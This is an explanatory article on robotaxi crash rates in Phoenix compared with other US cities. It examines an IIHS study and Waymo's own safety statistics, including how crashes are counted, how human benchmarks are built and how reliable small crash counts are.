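# Robotaxi crash rates in Phoenix compared with other US cities

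## The October 2026 report and what a crash rate measures

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates without a human driver. Several companies run them on US streets, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has by far the longest public record. On October 1, 2026, Garrett Archer of the Phoenix television station ABC15 published *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*. Archer wrote in the summary that robotaxi data, now from Waymo and soon from Tesla, keep indicating that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that a "new study" had found this gap to be widest in Phoenix.

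Archer did not name the study there, but the best fit is a paper from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Phoenix had the lowest robotaxi crash rate of the four cities and the widest gap between Waymo and human drivers, 76%. On July 28, Axios (2026) reported to its Phoenix readers that Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, with Austin an exception. Two days later, an interviewer at the public radio station KJZZ (2026) asked co-author David Kidd why the numbers were better in Phoenix than elsewhere.

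It is still an inference that Archer meant this paper. IIHS announced it on July 23, ten weeks before the ABC15 story, and newer figures existed. Waymo's own safety statistics now run to June 2026 and were in the news in September, including in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). But Waymo charts four kinds of crash by city, and Phoenix has neither the lowest rate nor the widest gap in any of them, so those statistics are very unlikely to be the source of Archer's headline.

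### Waymo's service in Phoenix

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the driving automation scale from the standards body SAE International, which means they drive themselves without human supervision, within set places and conditions. Level 2 systems available to ordinary car buyers, such as Ford's BlueCruise, need a driver who stays alert and ready to take over at every moment. At Level 3, a human must sit in the driver's seat and respond when the car signals for help. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, under all conditions, but none exists yet, according to IIHS in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

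A Level 4 fleet builds up its crash record only on the streets where its operator runs it, so comparisons between cities depend on where each fleet operates. In Phoenix that area has grown a great deal. Waymo (2020) opened its driverless service there to the general public in October 2020, after about a year of rides for a select group. The service area was then 50 square miles, according to Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020). Waymo (2022) began public rides between downtown Phoenix and Sky Harbor airport in December 2022. By May 2023 Waymo (2023) had connected its downtown and eastern suburban areas and added Scottsdale, for a total of 180 square miles, and in June 2024 Waymo (2024) expanded to 315. In Business Phoenix's *Waymo Expands into East Valley with 55-Square-Mile Addition* later reported that adding Gilbert and more of Chandler had brought the area above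 350 square miles, though Waymo's *Where you can go* still lists 315. "Phoenix" in these statistics therefore means a good part of the metropolitan area, including suburbs, and the area covered was much smaller and more suburban in 2021 than in 2026.

Waymo's mileage grew faster than its service area. Its cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to company figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. By the end of June 2026 the total there had reached 92.1 million, more than in any other city and about a third of the 271.3 million miles that Waymo counts altogether. The San Francisco Bay Area had 82.4 million and Los Angeles 67.1 million. The IIHS paper covers about 50 million miles across four cities, so roughly four fifths of those 271.3 million miles were driven after its data end.

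All of these miles are driverless, meaning that no human is in the driver's seat. Waymo calls them "rider-only", which is a little misleading because they include trips without a rider, such as a drive to a pickup or back to a depot to charge. Miles supervised by a human test driver do not count, and neither do crashes on those miles. A mile still counts as driverless if a remote human agent gives the car information in a confusing situation.

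### From crashes to a crash rate

A crash rate needs a count of crashes and a count of miles, and each of these is less simple than it looks.

The crash rate's numerator counts crash involvements, meaning one vehicle's part in one crash. A collision between two cars is one crash but two involvements, and confusing the two measures can reverse a result. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving about 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. Waymo calculates the resulting rates as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate is always of the second kind, because the company counts only its own cars' crashes and miles. A hypothetical fleet with 2.5 involvements per million miles would look worse than human drivers when compared with the 1.9 figure, but better when compared with 3.3, which is the right comparison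 because it also counts vehicles.

Involvements count regardless of fault. A robotaxi that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light has had one, as a human driver would. The crash rate, which is the number of involvements per million miles, therefore measures how often a vehicle ends up in a crash, and that depends partly on the street and the other people using it. Dense districts generally have higher crash rates than sparse ones, so the same car with the same software could well have a higher rate in San Francisco than in Scottsdale. This is the main reason to be careful with a claim about the "lowest crash rate."

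Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. Since 2021 a federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Until a change in June 2025, the rule covered practically any physical contact. One report concerned a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Few people would call the police about that, so researchers have to set a threshold before comparing rates. Teoh and colleagues kept the crashes that, in their judgment, a reasonable person would have reported to police, and found 1.10 involvements per million miles for Waymo in Phoenix. Waymo uses outcomes that are easier to identify, such as an injury or an inflated airbag. Its Phoenix rate is 0.56 for crashes with any reported injury and 0.01 for those with a serious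 injury or a death. The periods differ too, but most of the spread comes from the threshold, so readers need to know the threshold to interpret a crash rate.

Companies must report crashes, but no federal rule requires them to report how many miles their cars have driven. "Waymo does it voluntarily," Kidd told KJZZ. Its competitors publish little or no mileage data, so the robotaxi crash rates in this debate are in practice Waymo crash rates.

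### The lowest rate and the widest gap

To judge whether a robotaxi crash rate is good, researchers compare it with a benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in the same city. They calculate the benchmark by counting vehicles in police-reported crashes in state records and dividing by an estimate of the total miles driven. Both IIHS and Waymo exclude freeways from the benchmark because Waymo's cars drove few or no driverless miles on them during the periods studied. Waymo has since carried passengers on freeways but suspended those rides in November, as Focal News reported in *Waymo Halts Freeway Robotaxi Service in Phoenix and Other Markets* (2026). The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. It describes how people in a city actually drive, on average, and Teoh and colleagues state explicitly that beating it does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe".

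The gap is how far, in percent, the robotaxi rate lies below that benchmark:

gap = (1 − robotaxi rate ÷ human benchmark) × 100

Two invented cities show what can happen. In each of them robotaxis have driven 10 million miles.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crash involvements | 10 | 15 |
| Robotaxi crash rate (per million miles) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Human benchmark (per million miles) | 3.0 | 6.0 |
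| Gap | 67% | 75% |

Which city is "safest" depends on whether its robotaxis are compared with robotaxis elsewhere or with local human drivers. City A has the lowest robotaxi crash rate, so a robotaxi there is least likely to be in a crash over the next mile. Robotaxis improve most on local drivers in City B, which has the widest gap between human and robotaxi crash rates because its human drivers crash so much more often.

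The gap is also the more easily distorted of the two numbers. If police in City B had recorded fewer of the human crashes, and the benchmark were 4.0 instead of 6.0, the gap would drop to about 63% and City A would lead on both numbers, even though the robotaxis had driven no differently. A ranking of cities by gap therefore partly reflects how their human drivers perform and how thoroughly police record those drivers' crashes.

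If the human benchmark were the same everywhere, the city with the lowest robotaxi rate would also have the widest gap. A city also always leads on both measures if it has the lowest robotaxi rate and the highest benchmark. In the IIHS paper, Phoenix has both the lowest robotaxi crash rate and the highest human crash rate of the four cities. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, different cities lead on the two measures, as in the example of the invented cities. Austin has the lowest robotaxi rate, and San Francisco has the widest gap.

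Archer's story combines two claims, the lowest rate in the headline and the widest gap in the summary. If the story is based on the IIHS paper, it represents the paper fairly. But evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, so each needs to be checked separately against newer data.

### Which cities are in the running

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was carrying the public in 14 cities by September 2, 2026. In October, the company opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app (*From the road*, 2026). Most of these cities do not yet have a usable published crash rate. IIHS found roughly one crash involvement per million miles in Phoenix, and at around that rate a new fleet can drive for months before it has more than a handful of crashes to count.

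In the IIHS data, Austin's robotaxi crash rate is 3.6 per million miles, more than three times the Phoenix rate, but it is based on two crashes, too few for a reliable rate. One more crash would have raised it to 5.4, and one fewer would have cut it to 1.8. IIHS notes that the Austin sample was relatively small, and leaving Austin out reduces the comparison to three cities.

Waymo shows city results only where it has enough miles for a statistical comparison. As of June 2026, that meant the four cities in the IIHS paper plus Atlanta, which has 8.6 million miles and is still missing from one of the four charts. New York, Chicago and Houston appear in neither source, so any ranking of major US cities based on the evidence available in October 2026 covers only four or five of them. The rates also reflect little winter driving, because none of the included cities gets much snow.

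## An independent reading of federal crash reports

The IIHS paper compares federal crash reports from robotaxi companies with police records from the same four urban areas. It is a preprint that has been submitted to a journal.

The study is only partly independent, because the companies write the crash reports and the mileage comes from Waymo. Teoh and Kidd have also written a checklist for such studies with several of the researchers behind Waymo's own comparisons. On the other hand, Teoh and colleagues did the work for IIHS, which is funded by car insurers that lose money if they underestimate how often robotaxis crash. IIHS also judged for itself which crashes should count, and the whole comparison depends on that judgment.

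### What companies had to report

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order to learn quickly about crashes that might point to a defect in an automated vehicle, not to measure crash rates. Most of the incidents in the study fell under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), in force from May 2023 to June 2025. It defined a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that caused, or allegedly caused, any damage or injury. A company also had to report some crashes in which its car touched nothing, if the car contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision, for instance by braking. A crash qualified only if the automation was engaged during the impact or at some point in the 30 seconds before it, so a crash could qualify even if a test driver had taken over up to 30 seconds earlier.

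Companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. They had five days if a vehicle needed towing or an airbag inflated, and until the middle of the following month for everything else. The clock started when a company heard of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it had verified the facts. The order named more than 100 manufacturers and operators, which could be fined up to $26,315 a day for a violation.

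Human drivers are not subject to the federal reporting rules for robotaxis. They generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than a set amount of damage, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report crashes because they don't bother or fear higher insurance premiums. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The federal database therefore includes nearly every robotaxi crash, even minor ones, while police databases include perhaps half of the crashes between human drivers, mostly the more serious ones.

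Comparing the federal reports directly with police records would be badly misleading. Even after the IIHS researchers cleaned the federal data, 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars remained. Over 50 million miles, that is 7.4 per million miles, or 83% more than the rate for human drivers in police records.

The reports have other limitations. Under the 2023 version of the order, every company connected with a vehicle had to report its crash separately, and each update repeated the whole form. A company could also ask NHTSA to keep its written description of the crash confidential. NHTSA cautions in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted the counts for miles driven or operating area, and that differences in either can undermine comparisons between companies. Since June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has generally required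 only one report per crash and set a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting many minor crashes, but the IIHS data predate these changes.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The files for July 2021 to December 2024 contained 1,692 records, many of them duplicates. General Motors, for example, filed its own report on each crash involving Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, and the contractor that handles Waymo's test drivers did the same for supervised Waymo cars. Merging the duplicates left 977 incidents.

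They then removed 239 of these, about a quarter, some for more than one reason. In 107, a human had been driving. In 88, the incident had happened off the public road, in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways, which police crash records usually leave out. In 76, there had been no real crash; for example, a car had run over small debris or the arm of a parking gate had come down on it. They kept crashes in which a test driver had grabbed the wheel at the last moment to avoid an impact, so these still counted against the robotaxi. They also removed two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

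Of these 736, the researchers considered 159, or 22%, serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, Cruise for 50, the robotaxi company Zoox for 10 and all others for 10. Usable mileage was available only for Waymo's driverless operation, so the researchers had to base the crash rate on the 64 Waymo crashes with no human at the wheel. The automation was also driving in the other 25 Waymo crashes, with a person supervising it. Edelstein (2026), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers*, was therefore mistaken in writing that only the 64 were in autonomous mode.

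### The "reasonable person" test

The researchers read each narrative and kept a crash if they judged that a reasonable person would have reported it to police had the car carried no expensive sensors or company name. They disregarded the sensors because a light knock can break equipment worth more than $1,000 or disable a robotaxi so that it needs a tow. With a simple dollar threshold, the study would have counted bumps that would only scratch an ordinary car.

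Teoh and Kidd took a similar approach in 2017 with Google's self-driving cars. They asked whether each crash met the legal reporting threshold, which did not account for how often human drivers ignore that threshold. The new question is meant to account for both the threshold and drivers' disregard of it, because it concerns what people actually do.

The researchers always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had inflated. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they considered a police report unlikely. Otherwise they weighed the type of impact, the damage, the injuries and the reason for any tow. All three researchers took part, and two had to agree on each case, discussing it if they did not. They do not report how often they disagreed, so it is hard to tell how closely three other readers would have matched their 159. The narratives were also hard to judge because nearly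 all contained redactions, and a phrase such as "sustained minor damage" can cover a wide range of damage.

The coders did at least keep a larger share of the more severe crashes. They kept 14% of the incidents in which the automated car was stopped and 55% of those in which it was going 45 mph or faster. They kept 83% of head-on crashes but only 7% of those in which a vehicle was backing up, and they kept all six incidents with a serious injury.

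Teoh and colleagues also checked whether each federal report mentioned police involvement, such as an investigation or a police report. Such mentions appeared for 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those they had rejected. The percentages fall in the expected order, which suggests that the coders were consistent. Teoh and colleagues also infer that their count is probably too high, because many of the crashes they kept had no recorded police involvement.

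That inference is doubtful because the rejected group is so large. Police were involved in 16% of the 577 rejected incidents, or about 92. Adding the corresponding shares of the 79 "maybe" and 80 "yes" cases gives about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 that the study kept. Police may come to a trivial bump because one of the cars has no driver, though, so 180 is not clearly the better number. If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless cars, they would have had about 83 crashes instead of 64, and their crash rate would be 59% below that of human drivers instead of 68%.

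By contrast, counting the "maybe" cases raises Waymo's estimated rate. They make up 39 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and the researchers counted every one as reportable. With only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's rate would have been 0.50 per million miles, or 88% below the human rate. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the coders had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they excluded, or 45%. The exact size of the gap depends on the coders' judgment, but it is implausible that they made enough errors to account for all of it.

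### The four cities

The human rates in the table cover each whole urban area, apart from its freeways, and use federal estimates of the miles driven there.

| | Waymo crash involvements | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.17 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
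| San Francisco | 25 | 16.03 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% to 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 49.96 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

*Rates are crash involvements per million miles. For Austin, the paper gives 3% and the press release 4%, which is a matter of rounding.*

The pooled result is the most reliable number in the table. Waymo's rate is 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so allowing only for chance, it is 60% to 75% below the human rate. Pooling could have distorted this result, because Waymo drove 56% of its miles in Phoenix and only 10% in Los Angeles, while the human miles are split almost equally between those two areas. But weighting the four human rates by Waymo's own mileage gives a gap of 67%, which is nearly the same. The result is also similar to earlier findings cited in the paper, 64% for Google's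 cars in 2017 and 55% for Waymo in 2024.

Phoenix comes first on both measures, but by very different margins. Its robotaxi rate is 1.10, compared with 1.16 in Los Angeles. With one crash fewer, Los Angeles would have had a rate of 0.97 and ranked first, so the order of the two cities depends on a single decision by the coders, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Phoenix leads San Francisco by more on both measures, and the difference between these two cities comes more from the human crash rates than from Waymo's. Waymo's rate is about 40% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, while the human rate is about half of Phoenix's.

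Errors in the coding would therefore matter much more in some cities than in others. Thirteen additional crashes would have eliminated Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, compared with about 100 in Phoenix.

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggested that the differences between cities may only reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. This objection applies more to the gap than to the robotaxi rate, because the same three people applied the same question to robotaxi crashes in every city, whereas the human crashes come from the police of three states with different rules and habits. Lenient coding doesn't seem to explain Phoenix's low robotaxi rate either. Across all companies, the researchers kept 33% of the incidents there, compared with 19% in San Francisco and Austin and 13% in Los Angeles.

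The city pattern looks quite different for crashes with injuries. Waymo had seven of these in Phoenix, five in San Francisco, two in Los Angeles and none in Austin. Its injury crash rate per million miles was 0.25 in Phoenix, 0.31 in San Francisco and 0.39 in Los Angeles, compared with human rates of 1.33, 1.27 and 1.73. Waymo's rate was therefore lower than the human rate by roughly 81% in Phoenix, 76% in San Francisco and 77% in Los Angeles. Phoenix still has the largest reduction, but San Francisco's is close, and the remaining differences mean little with so few crashes. The 35% for San Francisco in the headline comparison must therefore come mainly from crashes without injuries, for which police records are least reliable.

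### Crash types and who hit whom

Every two-car rear-end collision has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit, so among human drivers the two numbers are equal. Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times.

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same 50 million miles, based on the rates in police records. The last column shows the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate, with its 95% confidence interval.

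| Crash type | Waymo | At the human rate | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| T-bone or angled collision | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 39 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Head-on | 3 | 7 | 0.45 (0.14–1.38) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
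| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest in the crashes that depend most on its own driving. It had 91% fewer crashes in which it struck the car in front. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent, with four where human drivers would have had about 27. A robotaxi can do less to avoid being hit from behind, and the reduction in those crashes is smaller, at 40%, with an uncertainty interval that just includes no difference. Smooth, predictable braking may still prevent some of these collisions, but the data are not sufficient to tell.

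The study shows no clear advantage for cyclists. Waymo had three cyclist crashes, where human drivers would normally have had two or three, and the interval runs from a large reduction to more than three times the human rate. Robotaxis may also have met more cyclists per mile than the average car in these urban areas, because they drove in a smaller part of each area. The pedestrian figure looks much better, but it is based on one crash and its interval also includes no difference. The same is true of head-on crashes, although Claims Journal reported that Teoh saw an advantage for Waymo there too.

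Teoh told the magazine that Waymo's cars were "getting into less egregious types of crashes". The details mostly support this. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes and was the striking vehicle in 11. The authors thought it was the main contributor in five crashes and possibly in another five. In the other 54 (84%), they put the main responsibility elsewhere. But they relied on accounts written by the robotaxi companies, usually without the other driver's version. The counts by crash type are less affected by this problem, because it is harder to misdescribe which end of a car was hit than who caused the collision.

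For Phoenix, the only figure on the same question combines all companies and includes supervised cars. The researchers considered the automated vehicle a main or possible main contributor in five of 45 reportable crashes there (11%), compared with 14 of 82 (17%) in San Francisco. This fits the idea that Phoenix is easier for automated cars, but the difference is too small to establish it.

No one died in a crash with a Waymo in driverless operation during the study period, but a fleet that drove exactly like people could easily have had no fatal crashes either. Human drivers in the same areas were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so about one would be expected over Waymo's 50 million miles.

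### Empty cars and injury counts

Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers. This gap was wider than the one for crashes overall, partly because robotaxis often have nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 were empty. Only property damage occurred in 25 of those 31 crashes (81%), compared with 18 of the 33 (55%) involving cars with passengers.

Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* reported this as nearly half of Waymo's miles being driven with no humans in the car. The paper gives the share of crashed cars that were empty, not the share of miles driven empty. Waymo has not released its mileage by whether a passenger was on board, so the researchers could not calculate that share or a separate crash rate for occupied cars.

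A rough correction is still possible. If the 31 empty cars had carried passengers, and their crashes had led to injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, the number of crashes with a known or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29. If confirmed injuries had risen in proportion, Waymo's injury crash rate would have been about 74% below the human rate instead of 81%. This suggests that empty seats explain only a modest part of the gap, though it assumes that empty and occupied cars have similar crashes, which nobody has shown.

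Teoh and colleagues accept that this is a statistical bias, but add that having fewer people at risk can also be a real benefit for the population. When an empty car is hit, there is one less person to hurt. The benefit shrinks, or even reverses, if robotaxis add to traffic, because each empty mile is also a chance to hit someone else. Streetsblog USA cited a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than human-driven Uber and Lyft cars. A rate per mile cannot capture this effect, because a fleet could have fewer crashes per mile than the cars it replaces and still cause more crashes in total if it drives enough extra miles.

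The coding of injuries adds another uncertainty. Across all companies, the researchers judged 31 of 56 incidents with a minor injury not to be reportable, so they did not count these among the robotaxis' injury crashes. They also left out seven driverless Waymo crashes with unknown injuries. Had all seven involved an injury, the gap would still have been 72%. Waymo got nearly the same result without a "reasonable person" test, which supports the finding. The company told Claims Journal that its analysis of 56.7 million miles had found 79% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers.

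### Slower streets

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where human drivers had about a fifth of theirs. The police data lack a speed limit for 24% of the human crashes, but even if all of these had happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, the human share there would be only 31%.

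The difference in roads is therefore real, and the study acknowledges that it could explain some of the difference in crash rates and severity. A collision at 20 mph does less damage than one at 45 mph, so fewer people get hurt and fewer crashes are worth reporting. Electrek concluded that Waymo's crash rate may look lower than it should. That is probably right for injuries, but it is less clear that slower roads reduce the number of crashes, because slow city streets also tend to have more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians per mile. Settling the question would require mileage by speed limit for both robotaxis and human drivers, and the study had neither.

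The lack of mileage data also limits what one can conclude from crashes at night. Electrek found it interesting that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers, even though lidar and radar do not depend on visible light. A taxi fleet with many evening customers would show the same pattern even if it drove just as well at night as by day.

The result does not apply to freeways at all, and 22% of the police-reported crashes of human drivers in these areas happen there.

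### How much 64 crashes can show

Journalists drew different conclusions from the same small number of crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* described the study as some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. Edelstein called the limitations of the data "the real takeaway". Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* was the harshest, accusing IIHS of "statistical gymnastics" and objecting that only 22% of the robotaxi data remained after cleaning. It also doubted that comparing 89 robotaxi crashes with 24 million crashes of human drivers was statistically relevant.

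The researchers had to remove many incidents, because leaving in minor scrapes on the robotaxi side only would have made the comparison unfair. The objection about 22% is therefore wrong, though one can argue about which incidents they removed.

Comparing 89 with 24 million uses the wrong numbers. The robotaxi crash rate is based on 64 crashes, and the human benchmark on about 900,000 crash involvements in the four urban areas, not the whole country. More importantly, the large human sample doesn't weaken the comparison, because it leaves very little random error in the benchmark. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of robotaxi crashes. The 95% interval for a count of 64 extends about a quarter in either direction, so the ratio of 0.32 has a range of 0.25 to 0.40, far below the human benchmark of 1.0.

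Jalopnik has a point about the detail. Sixty-four crashes are enough to show that Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human benchmark overall, but too few to show it separately for each of four cities or a dozen crash types.

Teoh and colleagues called their method of coding narratives "unsustainable" because of the labor involved, but the article also quotes this remark as if it conceded that the results are weak. Another group of researchers, who read the federal narratives up to June 2025, only six months further, had nearly 50% more incidents to review. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, to adopt the injury scale that police databases use, and to require all companies to report their mileage by month and place. Waymo supports an industry standard that would cover airbags and an injury scale, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now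 being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026). With such data, researchers could update the comparison between cities every month without having to guess what a reasonable person would have done.

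## Waymo's own comparisons by city

Waymo's Safety Impact page counts crashes by their outcome, so it avoids the judgment Teoh and colleagues had to make about which robotaxi crashes a person would have reported to police. Waymo updates the page as new federal crash reports come out. The latest edition, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times as many as the IIHS paper, and puts the cities in a different order.

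### Which crashes count

Waymo identifies its crashes from the reports it files under the Standing General Order and sorts them into four overlapping categories. The broadest, any reported injury, covers crashes in which anyone inside or outside the Waymo was hurt or allegedly hurt at any point, however slightly. The second covers crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and the third covers those in which one inflated in the Waymo. The fourth, serious injury or worse, covers crashes in which police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

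These counts leave out many minor collisions that appear in the federal reports. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was waiting in a legal parking space, because police data exclude such vehicles too.

The serious-injury count has a weakness that the other three lack. Waymo requests the police report only if the federal report alleged a serious injury or a death, and it counts the crash only if police agreed. If the federal report called an injury moderate and police called it incapacitating, the crash would not count, whereas a human driver's crash would count based on the police report alone. Waymo also excludes crashes as "unknown" if it could not get the police report in time. Serious crashes are so rare that missing one or two would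 matter.

### The human benchmark

*Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2024) derives the human crash rates on which Waymo's benchmarks are based, and includes only passenger vehicles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) has since added freeway benchmarks, which the Safety Impact page does not yet use.

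For injury crashes, Waymo then corrects for underreporting. NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the gap would be 74% instead of 82% for all cities together, and between 57% and 58% instead of 71% in Phoenix. The cities would rank in the same order, because Waymo applies the same national factor everywhere. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location.

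Carscoops wrote that robotaxis are "likely even safer than the figures suggest" because so many human crashes go unreported. Waymo already corrects for this in its injury-crash comparison, so applying the argument there counts the correction twice. The argument holds for airbag deployments and serious injuries, where Waymo makes no correction.

### Reweighting by district

A county average includes many streets where robotaxis seldom go. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked what the human crash rate would be if people spread their driving over the map as Waymo does. All five authors worked for Waymo. Their method, which the company now uses on its page, has five steps:

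1. Divide the county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometers, or half a square mile.
2. Place each police-reported crash in its cell. Chen and colleagues used crashes from 2022.
3. Estimate how far people drive in each cell by multiplying the length of each road by its average daily traffic. If a road crosses several cells, split its traffic in proportion to its length in each.
4. Divide crash involvements by miles to get a human crash rate for each cell.
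5. Average these rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the miles Waymo drove there.

As a formula:

reweighted benchmark = sum over all cells of (Waymo miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

An invented county with only two districts shows the effect.

| | Suburb | Downtown | Whole county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human miles (millions) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human crash involvements | 160 | 120 | 280 |
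| Human crash rate (per million miles) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Robotaxi miles (millions) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

People do 80% of their driving in the suburb, so the county rate of 2.8 crashes per million miles is close to the suburban rate of 2.0. The robotaxis do half of their driving downtown, so their benchmark is (5 × 2.0 + 5 × 6.0) ÷ 10 = 4.0, or 1.43 times the county rate. If they had 14 crash involvements over their 10 million miles, their rate of 1.4 would be 50% below the county average and 65% below the reweighted benchmark. If they had driven only in the suburb and had the same crash rate, the benchmark would be 2.0 and their rate would be 30% below it.

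Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. They left out Austin because Waymo had driven too little there. The table gives the factor by which the method changed each county's benchmark.

| | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 1.14 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
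| Serious injury or worse | 1.20 | 1.47 | 0.99 |

Nearly every factor is above 1, so the adjustment usually makes Waymo look better. It would be suspicious if it always did, but the factor depends on where the cars drive, as it should, and is sometimes close to or below 1. Waymo's first Phoenix fleet, Chrysler Pacificas that drove only in the suburb of Chandler, got a factor of 1.01 for police-reported crashes. In San Francisco, where Waymo began in the quiet Sunset neighborhood, the factor was at first below 1 and rose only when the cars moved into the busy northeast of the city.

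The method accounts only roughly for where Waymo's cars drive. A half-mile cell can hold both a fast arterial road and a residential side street, and the method assigns both the same crash rate. Smaller cells would not help much, because the traffic data lack many local roads and police do not always record a crash's exact location. Since the IIHS data suggest that Waymo's cars use slower streets than human drivers do, some mismatch probably remains.

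The benchmarks on Waymo's page also don't adjust for time of day. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when there are more crashes per mile, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Adjusting for time of day alone would have raised San Francisco's injury benchmark by another 5% and its airbag benchmark by 16%, so the city's benchmarks may be a little too low. Chen and colleagues had to use human traffic data from 2016 for this adjustment, and they had none for Phoenix or Los Angeles.

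Reweighting changes the human crash rate used for comparison but not Waymo's own rate in each city, so a low robotaxi rate in Phoenix could still be due to easier streets.

### Results through June 2026

The first table shows crashes with any reported injury. The rates and gaps come from Waymo's page, and the crash counts are the rates multiplied by the mileage.

| | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Gap |
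|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

*Rates are crash involvements per million miles.*

Austin has a slightly lower robotaxi rate than Phoenix, and three cities have a wider gap between Waymo's rate and the human benchmark. Austin's lead is very small, since one more injury crash would have raised its rate to 0.57. San Francisco's gap is 19 percentage points wider than Phoenix's, almost entirely because its human benchmark is more than three times as high. Waymo's own rate is only about a fifth higher there.

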